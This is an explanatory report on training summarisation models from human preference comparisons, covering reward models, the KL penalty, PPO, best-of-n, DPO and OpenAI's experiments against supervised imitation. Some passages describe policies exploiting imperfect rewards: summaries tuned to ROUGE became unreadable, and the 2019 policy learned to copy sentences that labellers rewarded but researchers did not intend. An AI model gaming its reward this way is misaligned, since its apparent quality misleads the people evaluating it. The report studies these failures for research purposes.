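# Human preference feedback and reward modelling for summarisation, and how reinforcement learning scales compared with supervised imitation

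## What are the two ways of teaching a model to summarise?

Automatic summarisation produces a short text that keeps the main content of a longer one. Extractive systems copy sentences from the source, while abstractive systems write new ones. Developers train language models to write summaries in two main ways. In supervised imitation (also called behavioural cloning or supervised fine-tuning), they train the model to reproduce summaries that people wrote. In the second method, they ask people which of two summaries is better, train a second model to predict their answers, and use reinforcement learning to push the summariser towards what people prefer. OpenAI ran the central experiments on this second method between 2019 and 2022. A major question in this work is whether the method's advantage over imitation lasts or grows as models get bigger and human labels accumulate.

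### Pretraining, fine-tuning and imitation

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. The models in this report have between 774 million and 175 billion parameters. To generate text, a program picks a token using the predicted probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

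A pretrained model can summarise to some extent if its input includes a few examples, but fine-tuning, which continues training on a much smaller dataset drawn from the task, usually works better. For supervised imitation, that dataset consists of texts paired with summaries that people wrote (demonstrations), and training raises the probability that the model gives to each summary. In the notation of *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017), training maximises $\sum_t \log p(y^*_t \mid y^*_1,\dots,y^*_{t-1},x)$, where $x$ is the article and $y^*$ is the human summary. This sum weights every token equally, regardless of its meaning. During training, the model always predicts the next token from the preceding tokens of the human summary, never from tokens it generated itself.

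### Two datasets and a word-counting score

Most of the experiments use one of two datasets, whose summaries were not written for summarisation research. The first, CNN/DM, began as material for a reading test. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) collected 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail. Both publishers attach bullet points that summarise parts of the story, and the researchers blanked out one name at a time in those bullets to make about a million fill-in-the-gap questions. Summarisation researchers then used the same bullet points as reference summaries, the human-written summaries against which they train and test models. The version that Paulus and colleagues used has 287,113 training articles. After they truncated the longest texts, articles averaged 632 tokens and summaries 53.

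The second collection, TL;DR, is named after "too long; didn't read", the label that users of the forum site Reddit put on short summaries of their own long posts. The raw data contain about 3 million posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the most important of the OpenAI papers, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) kept only forums that a general reader could follow and only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. That left 123,169 posts, and they held back about 5% of these for testing.

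*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* uses TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts, instead of the better-known CNN/DM news dataset because copying from the article works too well on CNN/DM. The labellers hired to judge summaries preferred the first three sentences of a news article (a baseline known as lead-3) to the published bullet points. Copying does poorly on Reddit posts. However, the TL;DR reference summaries were written by anonymous users in a hurry, and nobody checked them.

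Human evaluation is slow, so the field has long relied on an automatic score. In *ROUGE*, Lin (2004) estimated that even a simple large-scale human evaluation would take over 3,000 hours of human effort, and proposed counting word overlap instead. The basic version, ROUGE-N, is the share of N-word runs in the reference summary that also appear in the candidate. One of Lin's examples shows its weakness. If the reference is "police killed the gunman", the candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score because each shares only the two-word run "the gunman" with the reference, even though the second reverses who killed whom. Another variant, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, and gives the two candidates different scores, 0.75 and 0.5.

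### One post, three summaries

Stiennon and colleagues print a short Reddit post with three summaries. The post is by a 20-year-old man who has his first ever date tomorrow. He had a girlfriend for three years but says they never actually went on dates. He met his date at a festival a few days ago, and they will cycle half an hour to the beach, though the weather isn't good enough for swimming. He is nervous and excited, and wants tips on what to bring and do.

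The poster's own TL;DR, the reference summary, calls this a first date "after 3 years in a relationship", adds that he is terrified and asks what to bring and do. A reader who saw only that line would probably think, not quite correctly, that he had just left a long relationship. The summary from a 6.7-billion-parameter imitation model is accurate but a little flat. It mentions a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and asks the same two questions, but omits that this is his first date, which is more or less why he posted. A model of the same size trained on human feedback includes the "first ever date", the bicycles, the request for tips, his nerves and a "Thanks!" Its summary is the longest of the three, at 28 words, compared with 25 for the imitation model's and 21 for the poster's. The researchers chose this post because it was short. The example illustrates the difference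 between the summaries but doesn't show how often it occurs.

Two of the three problems that Stiennon and colleagues see in imitation come from its training objective. First, the objective does not separate serious errors from trivial ones. Suppose the human wrote "terrified" and the model gave that word a probability of 0.1. The penalty is the same whether the model gave the other 0.9 to "nervous", which would have done nearly as well, or to "delighted", which would have reversed the meaning. Second, the objective rewards the model for giving probability to every demonstration in the dataset, so the model learns to copy poor or misleading examples along with good ones.

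The last complaint is that the model is trained only to continue text written by people, but in use it continues its own. An early mistake therefore puts it in a situation unlike anything in its training data, where further mistakes are more likely. Paulus and colleagues also describe this problem, which is usually called exposure bias. OpenAI's announcement of the 2020 results made the more general point that people mostly want good answers from a model, which is different from wanting a faithful imitation of human writing. These complaints are arguments rather than measured results.

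### Comparisons, reward models and reinforcement learning

The second method starts with a labeller, who reads a post and two or more summaries of it and picks the best. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found it much easier to get consistent comparisons from people than consistent scores, though a score out of ten might seem to give more information. Comparing summaries is also easier for the labeller than writing a demonstration, because recognising the better summary does not require being able to write it.

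A reward model then takes the labeller's place. In the OpenAI work it is a language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single score for a text and its summary instead of probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts it so that the summary the labeller chose tends to get the higher score. The difference between two summaries' scores gives a predicted probability that a person would prefer one to the other, much as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives a chance of winning. The reward model is necessary because the next stage needs judgements far faster than people can make them. In OpenAI's 2020 training runs it scored a million summaries, while the whole dataset of human comparisons behind those runs has 64,832 entries.

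In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes a summary and the reward model scores it. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring summaries more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The main experiments use an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). This stage uses no human-written summaries, but Stiennon and colleagues started the policy from the imitation model and subtracted a penalty from the reward as the policy moved away from that starting point. So in practice the second method is imitation plus a further stage, and the experiments mostly compare stopping after imitation with continuing with reinforcement learning.

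Researchers compare models by asking people to judge their summaries and reporting a win rate, the share of comparisons in which labellers prefer one source's summaries to another's. The comparison is usually with the dataset's human-written reference summaries, so 50% means that labellers pick the model's summary as often as the human one. The win rate depends on who is judging and doesn't show how much better the preferred summary is, and a longer summary may win simply by covering more. It also depends on what the model is compared with. OpenAI cautioned that its models had probably not reached human level even though labellers preferred their summaries to the references, because those references are not the best that people can write.

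### From ROUGE to human judgement

Researchers trained summarisation models with reinforcement learning before they trained them on human preferences. The usual training methods need a smooth function to improve, so they cannot directly maximise ROUGE, which is a count. Reinforcement learning can, because it only needs a score. Paulus and colleagues at Salesforce had their model produce two summaries of each article, one by random sampling and one by taking the most probable token at every step. They raised the probability of the sampled summary when it had the higher ROUGE score. This increased ROUGE, but human raters found the summaries from the version trained on ROUGE alone the least readable of those tested.

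In the same year, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tried reinforcement learning without a formula for the reward. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the one that better fitted a brief description of the task. On eight simulated robotics tasks, about 700 comparisons were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward formula, using 900 comparisons gathered in less than an hour.

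Comparisons were easy to justify for teaching a one-legged robot to backflip, because no person can demonstrate a backflip in that body. People can write summaries, so imitation is a serious alternative in summarisation, and comparisons have to be justified by their results.

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, combined the two lines of work. They used an existing set of crowd ratings for 500 CNN/DM articles, each with a reference summary and four system summaries. Five workers had rated each of the 2,500 summaries. ROUGE ranks whole systems reliably when averaged over many articles, but its rank correlation with the human ratings of individual summaries was only 0.26 to 0.29, depending on the variant, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This makes ROUGE a poor reward for reinforcement learning, which scores summaries one at a time. A reward model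 fitted to the ratings, with only the article and the summary as inputs and no reference, reached a correlation of about 0.5. Training it on pairwise preferences derived from the ratings worked slightly better than training it to predict the ratings themselves (0.505 against 0.487).

They then trained an existing abstractive summariser twice, once with ROUGE as the reward and once with the learned reward. Three people rated the results on 20 articles, on a scale from 1 to 3. The version trained with the learned reward averaged 2.20, compared with 1.75 for the ROUGE version. It was rated higher on 75% of the articles and lower on 15%, although its ROUGE scores fell. In a separate test with five raters and 30 articles, an extractive system using the learned reward scored 2.52, compared with 2.27 and 1.66 for two other systems, partly helped by a hand-set bonus for choosing any of an article's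 first three sentences.

These samples are small, but the differences are statistically significant and hard to dismiss as an artefact of ROUGE alone. They don't settle whether reinforcement learning beats imitation, because every rival system in the human tests was itself trained by reinforcement learning, with ROUGE as the reward. Böhm and colleagues also stress that they needed only 2,500 ratings, while the leading systems needed some 287,000 article–summary pairs. For the abstractive system, this comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage, because the component that rewrote the chosen sentences had already been trained with supervision, and the learned reward only influenced which sentences it received.

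OpenAI's first paper on the subject, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), was concurrent work that brought in large pretrained models. It used GPT-2, with 774 million parameters, and 60,000 human judgements for summarisation. For each judgement, a labeller chose the best of four candidates. The paper calls the resulting models "smart copiers", which copy whole sentences from the source but skip the irrelevant opening. Labellers preferred them to imitation models and to the human references, but not to lead-3. Stiennon and colleagues followed with models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters and supervised the labellers much more closely. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) extended the work to whole novels, using a model that summarises passages and then summarises the summaries.

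### What "scales better" can mean

Wu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning has "better scaling properties" than behavioural cloning. That phrase could mean at least three things, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

Scaling better can mean gaining more quality per added parameter. To test this, researchers keep the training data fixed, train models of several sizes with each method, and compare how quickly quality improves with size. If feedback training added 20 points to the win rate at every size, it would be the better method throughout, but neither method would scale better because both would improve at the same rate.

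It can also mean a larger gain per added label when the model's size is fixed and the number of demonstrations or comparisons grows. A thousand comparisons are not obviously equivalent to a thousand demonstrations, because a choice between two summaries carries at most one bit of information, while a demonstration is a few dozen tokens of text that somebody had to write.

Measuring the gain per added hour of human work avoids this problem, since both kinds of label take time. If a labeller can make three comparisons in the time it takes to write one summary, the fair match for 1,000 new demonstrations is 3,000 comparisons. Gain per hour is probably the figure that matters most to anyone with a labelling budget, though it leaves out computing, and reinforcement learning on the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days. Stiennon and colleagues could not supply this figure. Their imitation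 models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for free, while their comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work. They did not collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations, citing time and cost.

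## How is a summariser trained on human comparisons, step by step?

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a summariser by imitation, collected human comparisons of summaries, trained a reward model on those comparisons, and used it to train new policies with reinforcement learning. They then sent summaries from the new policies to the labellers and repeated the process. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt this pipeline with openly available models and published all their code. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Their results broadly match the original ones, and they list more than 20 implementation details, a few of which determine whether training works at all.

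### The starting model

Stiennon and colleagues pretrained their models on 200 to 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia, then used supervised learning to train them to imitate the summaries in the TL;DR dataset, going through it once. Every input contains the forum's name, the title, the post and the label "TL;DR:", in that order, and the model then writes its summary.

This imitation model is used at every later stage. It generates the first summaries for labellers to compare, and both the reward model and the policy start from a copy of its parameters. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a frozen copy of the imitation model.

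Summarisers copy much less from the source when reinforcement learning starts from an imitation model instead of the plain pretrained model. OpenAI tried both in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. The policies that started from the pretrained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on CNN/DM, compared with 6% and 30% for those that started from an imitation model.

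The model also has to learn when to stop. Training programs process texts in batches and fill out the shorter ones to the same length with padding tokens, which don't count towards the training objective. Many programmers use the end-of-text token as padding. The end-of-text token that closes each summary then doesn't count either, so the model never learns to produce it and often keeps writing. Huang and colleagues recommend a separate padding token, and their trained models always learned to end their summaries.

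### Choosing which summaries to compare

The reward model can only learn from the summaries that labellers see, so their source matters. Stiennon and colleagues took summaries from the current policy, the imitation models, the posters' own TL;DRs and several other sources. The batches they list add up to about 44% of the final comparisons for a model's summary against the reference summary, and about 41% for two samples from the same model. Just under a quarter of the comparisons included at least one summary from a policy already trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers admit that they had no systematic plan for this mixture and chose what seemed best at the time.

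Labellers compared summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was. The reward model's training objective uses only which summary the labeller preferred.

### From comparisons to a score

To turn choices into scores, the researchers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of a summary $y$ of a post $x$, then

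$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{preferred}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

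Suppose the reward model gives one summary a score of 1.2 and another 0.4. The gap of 0.8 implies a 69% probability that a labeller will prefer the first. If the labeller does, the loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$. If the labeller prefers the second, the loss is $-\log 0.31 = 1.17$, and the model changes more. This is because the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap is equal in size to the probability the model gave to the choice the labeller did not make, which is 0.69 if the labeller prefers the second summary and 0.31 if the labeller prefers the first.

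The reward model gives each summary a single score, so it cannot represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If A scores 0.8 more than B and B scores 0.8 more than C, then A must score 1.6 more than C, and the model predicts that labellers will prefer A to C 83% of the time. The model also learns equal scores for two summaries when labellers split evenly between them, whether the summaries are equally good or half the labellers prefer short summaries and half prefer thorough ones.

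The assumption extends to more than two options. In the 2019 experiments, labellers chose among four, and the loss was $-\log\big(e^{r(x,y_b)}/\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}\big)$, where $y_b$ is the chosen option. Reading the post takes much of a labeller's time, so showing four candidates yields more information from each reading.

The loss depends only on the difference between two summaries' scores, so adding 10 to the score of every summary of a post doesn't change it. The comparisons therefore don't determine where zero falls on the scale. After training, Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the reference summaries averaged 0. They also trained 3 to 10 copies of each reward model with different random seeds and kept the one that did best on held-out comparisons, because the order of the data and the random starting values of the new final layer both affected the outcome.

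Huang and colleagues point out that the network outputs a number at every token of the summary, but the loss uses only the number at the end-of-text token. In the reproduction, the other numbers were almost always negative. In one example from a 1-billion-parameter reward model, the output was −4.87 at the first token of the summary, 0.24 at the closing question mark and 0.65, the actual score, at the end-of-text token. A program that reads the score one position too early will still run, but it will train the policy on the wrong number.

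### The reward and the KL penalty

With the penalty for moving away from the imitation model, the full reward for a summary $y$ of a post $x$ is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the frozen imitation model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is positive when the policy has become more likely than the starting model to write this summary. Averaged over the policy's own summaries, it equals the KL divergence between the two.

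The penalty keeps the policy's output varied. Without it, the policy would maximise its reward by writing the single highest-scoring summary of each post every time. The penalty also keeps the output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. That training covered tens of thousands of fairly ordinary summaries, and the model's scores for strange ones are little better than guesses. The penalty makes strange summaries less likely but does not rule them out.

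In the main 2020 runs $\beta$ was 0.05, and the 6.7-billion-parameter policy ended up 14 nats from its starting point. The penalty therefore reduced its reward by an average of $0.05 \times 14 = 0.7$ units. After the penalty, the policy does better than the starting model only if its summaries score more than 0.7 higher on average. Under the reward model, a gap of 0.7 corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons with the starting model's summaries.

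At 14 nats, a typical summary from the trained policy is roughly a million times ($e^{14}$) more probable under that policy than under the starting model. Spread over 48 tokens, the maximum summary length, this is a factor of about 1.3 per token.

Small changes in $\beta$ can greatly affect how far the policy moves. When Stiennon and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter policies against one of their earlier reward models, the final distance was 3.8 nats with $\beta = 0.10$, 9.4 with 0.07 and 19 with 0.05. In the 2019 work, runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different distances. For some experiments the researchers therefore set a target distance and adjusted $\beta$ automatically, raising it by up to 2% per step when the policy was too far away and lowering it by up to 2% when it was too close. For summarisation they kept $\beta$ fixed, at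 0.03 on TL;DR and 0.1 on CNN/DM.

### Training the policy with PPO

PPO works in rounds. In each round, according to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024), the program collects samples with the current policy, estimates how much better or worse than expected each action turned out, and then updates both the policy and a second network that predicts the expected outcome. For summaries, each action is choosing one token.

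Each round in the 2020 setup began with a batch of posts, 512 for the smaller model and 256 for the larger. The policy wrote one summary per post. The reward model scored the finished summaries, and the frozen starting model supplied the probabilities needed for the KL penalty. The program then made four passes of updates over the batch, discarded it and sampled a new one. The larger model wrote a million summaries in total, which took about 3,900 rounds.

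This step needs no reference summaries, so Stiennon and colleagues could use a wider collection of 287,790 posts, minus about 5% held out. The collection included many posts whose TL;DRs had failed their quality filter. Training used each post between three and four times on average. Huang and colleagues guessed that the original run had reused the smaller imitation dataset, and their own runs went through its 116,722 posts between eight and nine times.

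Within a round, PPO limits how far each update can go. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability that the updated policy gives to token $t$, divided by the probability that the policy gave it when it wrote the summary. Let $A_t$ be the token's advantage, the estimate of how much better than expected it turned out. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

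where clipping replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Huang and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.2$. If a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, the objective rewards raising that probability to 0.12 and then goes flat. For a token with a negative advantage, it goes flat once the probability has dropped to 0.08. As *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), the paper that introduced the method, explains, maximising the unclipped version would lead to excessively large updates. Clipping is separate from the KL penalty. It restrains the policy relative to its own state at the start of the round, while the penalty restrains it relative to the imitation model over the whole of training.

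Clipping depends on an accurate ratio, so dropout must be disabled. Dropout is a common training technique that switches off random parts of a network on each pass to prevent overfitting. It makes the same policy give the same token a slightly different probability each time. As a result, the ratio is not exactly 1 before the first update, as it should be, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable. Huang and colleagues disabled dropout throughout, as the 2019 work had done for its policies.

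### A reward that comes only at the end

The reward model learned from comparisons of complete summaries, so it can't sensibly score a partial one. The policy therefore writes up to 48 tokens and receives a single score after the last. If the summary scores well, some of its tokens contributed to that and others did not, but the score alone doesn't show which. The KL penalty is easier to divide among tokens, because the logarithm for a whole summary is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. In the reproduction, the program applies the penalty token by token.

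PPO deals with this by training a value network, which takes the post and the summary so far and predicts the final reward. Suppose the prediction is 0.5 before a certain token and 0.9 after it. The token gets credit for the 0.4 increase, although no reward has arrived yet. This credit, called the advantage, also includes later changes in the prediction, with a weight that shrinks by 5% per token in both the original and the reproduction. The value network also accounts for how easy the post is. A summary that scores 1.0 should count against the policy if most summaries of that post score 1.5.

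In the 2019 work, the policy and the value function shared one network. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value function its own network because its predictions are poor early in training, and the large updates needed to correct them were partly destroying what the policy had learned in pretraining. Separate networks reached clearly higher reward in their test. Some of that gain may come from initialisation, though, since a separate value network can also start from the reward model's parameters, as theirs did in the main runs. Huang and colleagues also started the value network this way, and cite other work in which doing so improved the early updates and reduced drift.

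The program now needs more memory because it has to hold the policy, the frozen starting model, the reward model and the value network. At 6.7 billion parameters each, the four total nearly 27 billion. For their largest models, Huang and colleagues had to move two of the four out of GPU memory.

If the policy reaches the length limit without producing an end-of-text token, there is no valid position from which to read the reward model's score, so the program assigns a fixed score of −1. Huang and colleagues inferred that the 2020 runs did this, because the 2019 code used a similar rule and the released 2020 model always ends its summaries in time. The rule also discourages rambling if −1 is lower than the score the policy would otherwise get, which depends on the reward model's scale. In one of the reproduction's examples, a complete summary from an imitation model scored −3.4.

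### Going back to the labellers

As the policy improves, its summaries resemble those the labellers compared less and less, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. To correct this, researchers collect comparisons of the new policy's summaries and retrain the reward model.

The 2019 project did this continuously. Labellers judged fresh samples while the policy was training, and the program retrained the reward model 19 times, from scratch on all the labels so far. Collecting labels during training seemed to help with summarisation. Labellers preferred the resulting TL;DR policy to one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's samples 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, and 64% according to its table of results. On CNN/DM the figure was 65%. The researchers warn that training runs vary a lot and that repeating them with human labellers is expensive.

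But this arrangement was hard to run. A bug in any part stopped everything, the researchers could hardly debug one part at a time, and a careless labeller's answers might already have gone into the reward model before they identified the labeller. They recommended working in batches, with the reward model frozen while the policy trains. Stiennon and colleagues followed this advice. They trained successive reward models on about 10,800, 41,900, 47,100 and 64,700 comparisons, with each set including the previous one.

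### Best-of-n

A reward model can improve summaries without reinforcement learning. In best-of-$n$, the imitation model writes $n$ summaries of a post, the reward model scores them, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one. Stiennon and colleagues used this method to generate summaries for labellers and to test their reward models, with $n$ as high as 2,048.

Although no parameters change, the procedure as a whole behaves like a new policy, and its distance from the imitation model has a simple formula:

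$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

To see where it comes from, rank all the summaries that the imitation model might write by their score, and let $u$ be the fraction that score lower than a given one. A single random sample is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ samples falls below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over the chosen summaries:

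$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log u\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

because the last integral equals $-1/n$. With $n = 8$ the distance is 1.2 nats, and with $n = 512$ it is 5.2. Going from 8 samples to 512 multiplies the computing cost by 64 and adds only 4 nats.

The derivation assumes that scores are continuous and that no two samples are the same. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that the formula is an upper limit. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large $n$ is, best-of-$n$ sampling can at most always pick the better output, which puts it $\log 2$, or about 0.7 nats, from the original model, while the formula keeps growing. The formula is accurate when the $n$ samples are unlikely to include duplicates.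 This is probably close to true for summaries of several dozen tokens, sampled with some randomness, so the 2020 figures should be about right.

Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of $n$ summaries has a win rate of at most $n/(n+1)$ against one fresh sample from the same model, if the reward model's scores decide the winner. This is because each of the $n+1$ samples has the same chance of being the best. For $n = 8$, the limit is 89%.

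Best-of-n is practical because it has nothing to tune except $n$ and uses only the order of the scores, so their scale doesn't matter. In PPO, doubling all the scores has the same effect on the optimum as halving $\beta$. However, best-of-n has to generate $n$ summaries every time the system is used, while PPO's extra computation happens once, in training. Stiennon and colleagues found that when the two methods reached the same average reward, labellers judged the summaries to be of similar quality, but the PPO policy had moved further from the imitation model. The same distance in nats can therefore correspond to different amounts of improvement under the two methods.

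### What the best possible policy looks like

PPO searches for a good policy by trial and error, but the policy it is searching for can be written down exactly. The aim is to maximise, for each post, the average over the policy's summaries of

$$r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into minimising the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}$. Now define a new distribution,

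$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ simply makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this in, the quantity to be minimised becomes

$$\text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) - \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$.

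Statisticians call this an exponential tilt. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each summary by a factor that grows exponentially with the summary's score. When $\beta$ is very large, the factor is nearly the same for every summary, so the policy barely changes. A very small $\beta$ puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring summary. The method can only reweight summaries that the imitation model can already produce, because a summary with zero probability under that model still has zero probability after the multiplication.

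When $\beta$ is as small as 0.05, even a modest difference in score tilts the optimal policy steeply towards the higher-scoring summary. If the starting model was equally likely to write the two summaries that scored 1.2 and 0.4, the optimal policy would write the first $e^{0.8/0.05} = e^{16}$, or about nine million, times as often as the second, although the reward model's scores imply that nearly a third of labellers would prefer the second.

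PPO does not necessarily reach the optimum. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* already gave the formula for the optimum and compared it with trained policies on an artificial task, writing text with positive sentiment, where a classifier supplied the true reward. After two million samples, the number used in the paper's main experiments, a significant gap remained, and much longer training mostly closed it. The researchers estimated the optimum by drawing many samples from the starting model and reweighting them, which is practical only at small distances from that model.

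Nobody can use the formula directly to write summaries, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible summary. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows more than $10^{225}$ strings of 48 tokens.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around $Z(x)$. Their method, DPO, trains the policy on comparisons with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. It starts by solving the formula for the reward:

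$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The troublesome term is the same for every summary of a post. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two summaries' rewards, so the term cancels. What remains expresses the labellers' choices in terms of the policy, and the usual reward model loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{preferred}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_{\text{preferred}}\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}\right).$$

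Both probabilities are easy to compute, since the summaries already exist and the program only has to run the two models over them. The policy is in effect its own reward model, and its score for a summary is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the probability ratio.

At the start of training, the policy and the frozen model are identical, so every implied score is 0, every predicted preference is 50% and every comparison has a loss of 0.69. Each update then makes the preferred summary more probable and the rejected one less probable. The updates give more weight to comparisons that the implied scores get wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model can produce degenerate output.

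This method uses two models instead of four, generates no summaries during training and needs no value network. It still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption and needs a starting model similar to the one that wrote the compared summaries. If none exists, Rafailov and colleagues train one to imitate the preferred summaries.

In theory, DPO has the same optimum as training a reward model and then running PPO. With a limited number of comparisons, the two methods can give different results, because PPO uses scores for summaries the policy has just written, while DPO learns only from the pairs that labellers saw. In their own experiments on TL;DR, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO.

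Huang and colleagues trained explicit reward models and DPO policies on the same comparisons in the same order. At all three model sizes and with four random seeds, DPO's implied scores predicted held-out human choices less accurately than the reward models did. One suspected cause follows from the formula. An ordinary reward model can produce a score gap of 0.8 through its final layer. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value in these runs, a DPO policy has to shift the relative log-probability of the two summaries by 16 nats to produce the same gap, which means changing its predictions for many tokens. The implied scores of preferred and rejected summaries also both generally fell during training. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so it can fall while the policy becomes less likely to write even the preferred summary.

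### Variants in use in 2025 and 2026

All three ways of getting from comparisons to better summaries were still current in research in 2025 and 2026. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same clipped objective and learned value function that OpenAI used in 2020, and looks for an alternative to PPO's clipping. By March 2025, DPO had prompted enough follow-up work for its own survey, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which credits it with simpler implementation and more stable training. According to Huang and colleagues, developers of several open models, including Zephyr 7B, Tulu 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, had adopted DPO before then.

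Best-of-n can also be used to train a model. Meta's Llama 2 developers fine-tuned their model on its own best-of-n outputs, and several research groups have since trained models to reproduce the best-of-n distribution in a single sample. The extra samples are then generated during training rather than each time the model is used. This is again a form of imitation, with the model's own best summaries in place of human ones. In the 2025 version of their paper, Beirami and colleagues describe best-of-n as popular and list fine-tuning on its outputs alongside DPO and KL-penalised reinforcement learning. Research papers are weak evidence of how often developers use each method, especially for commercial models.

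## What does it take to collect human judgements worth training on?

A reward model learns what labellers reward, which can differ from what researchers asked them to reward. OpenAI had this problem in its first summarisation project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. The labellers liked the trained policies very much, but the researchers did not. The researchers concluded that label quality had probably limited their results, and OpenAI put much of the effort in its 2020 project into hiring, training and checking labellers.

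### The 2019 copying problem

The 2019 policy was trained on 60,000 choices among four summaries. To evaluate it, three labellers voted on each of 1,024 texts. The policy beat the reference summaries on 96% of TL;DR posts and 84% of CNN/DM articles, and beat an imitation model on 97% and 80%. But it beat lead-3, which copies the first three sentences, on only 45% of TL;DR posts and 40% of CNN/DM articles.

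The researchers called the policy's victory over human writers worrying. The policy mostly copied whole sentences from the source, so it had largely learned which ones to copy. It copied from the very beginning of 28% of Reddit posts, but from the beginning of only 0.2% of posts that open with a stock preamble. Even this skill at skipping preambles may not have come from human feedback, because the pretrained model skipped them too.

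One of the printed examples is a long post by a musician who admires the singer Emma Blackery. The poster's summary, which serves as the reference, is "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The policy's summary repeats several sentences from near the start of the post, almost word for word. Most people would prefer the policy's summary, and a 96% win rate is less impressive when some of the references are this poor.

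Copying also kept the summaries true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset and counted the accurate ones:

| Model | TL;DR | CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Imitation | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The models that paraphrased did it badly, often swapping names or joining parts of different sentences into something false.

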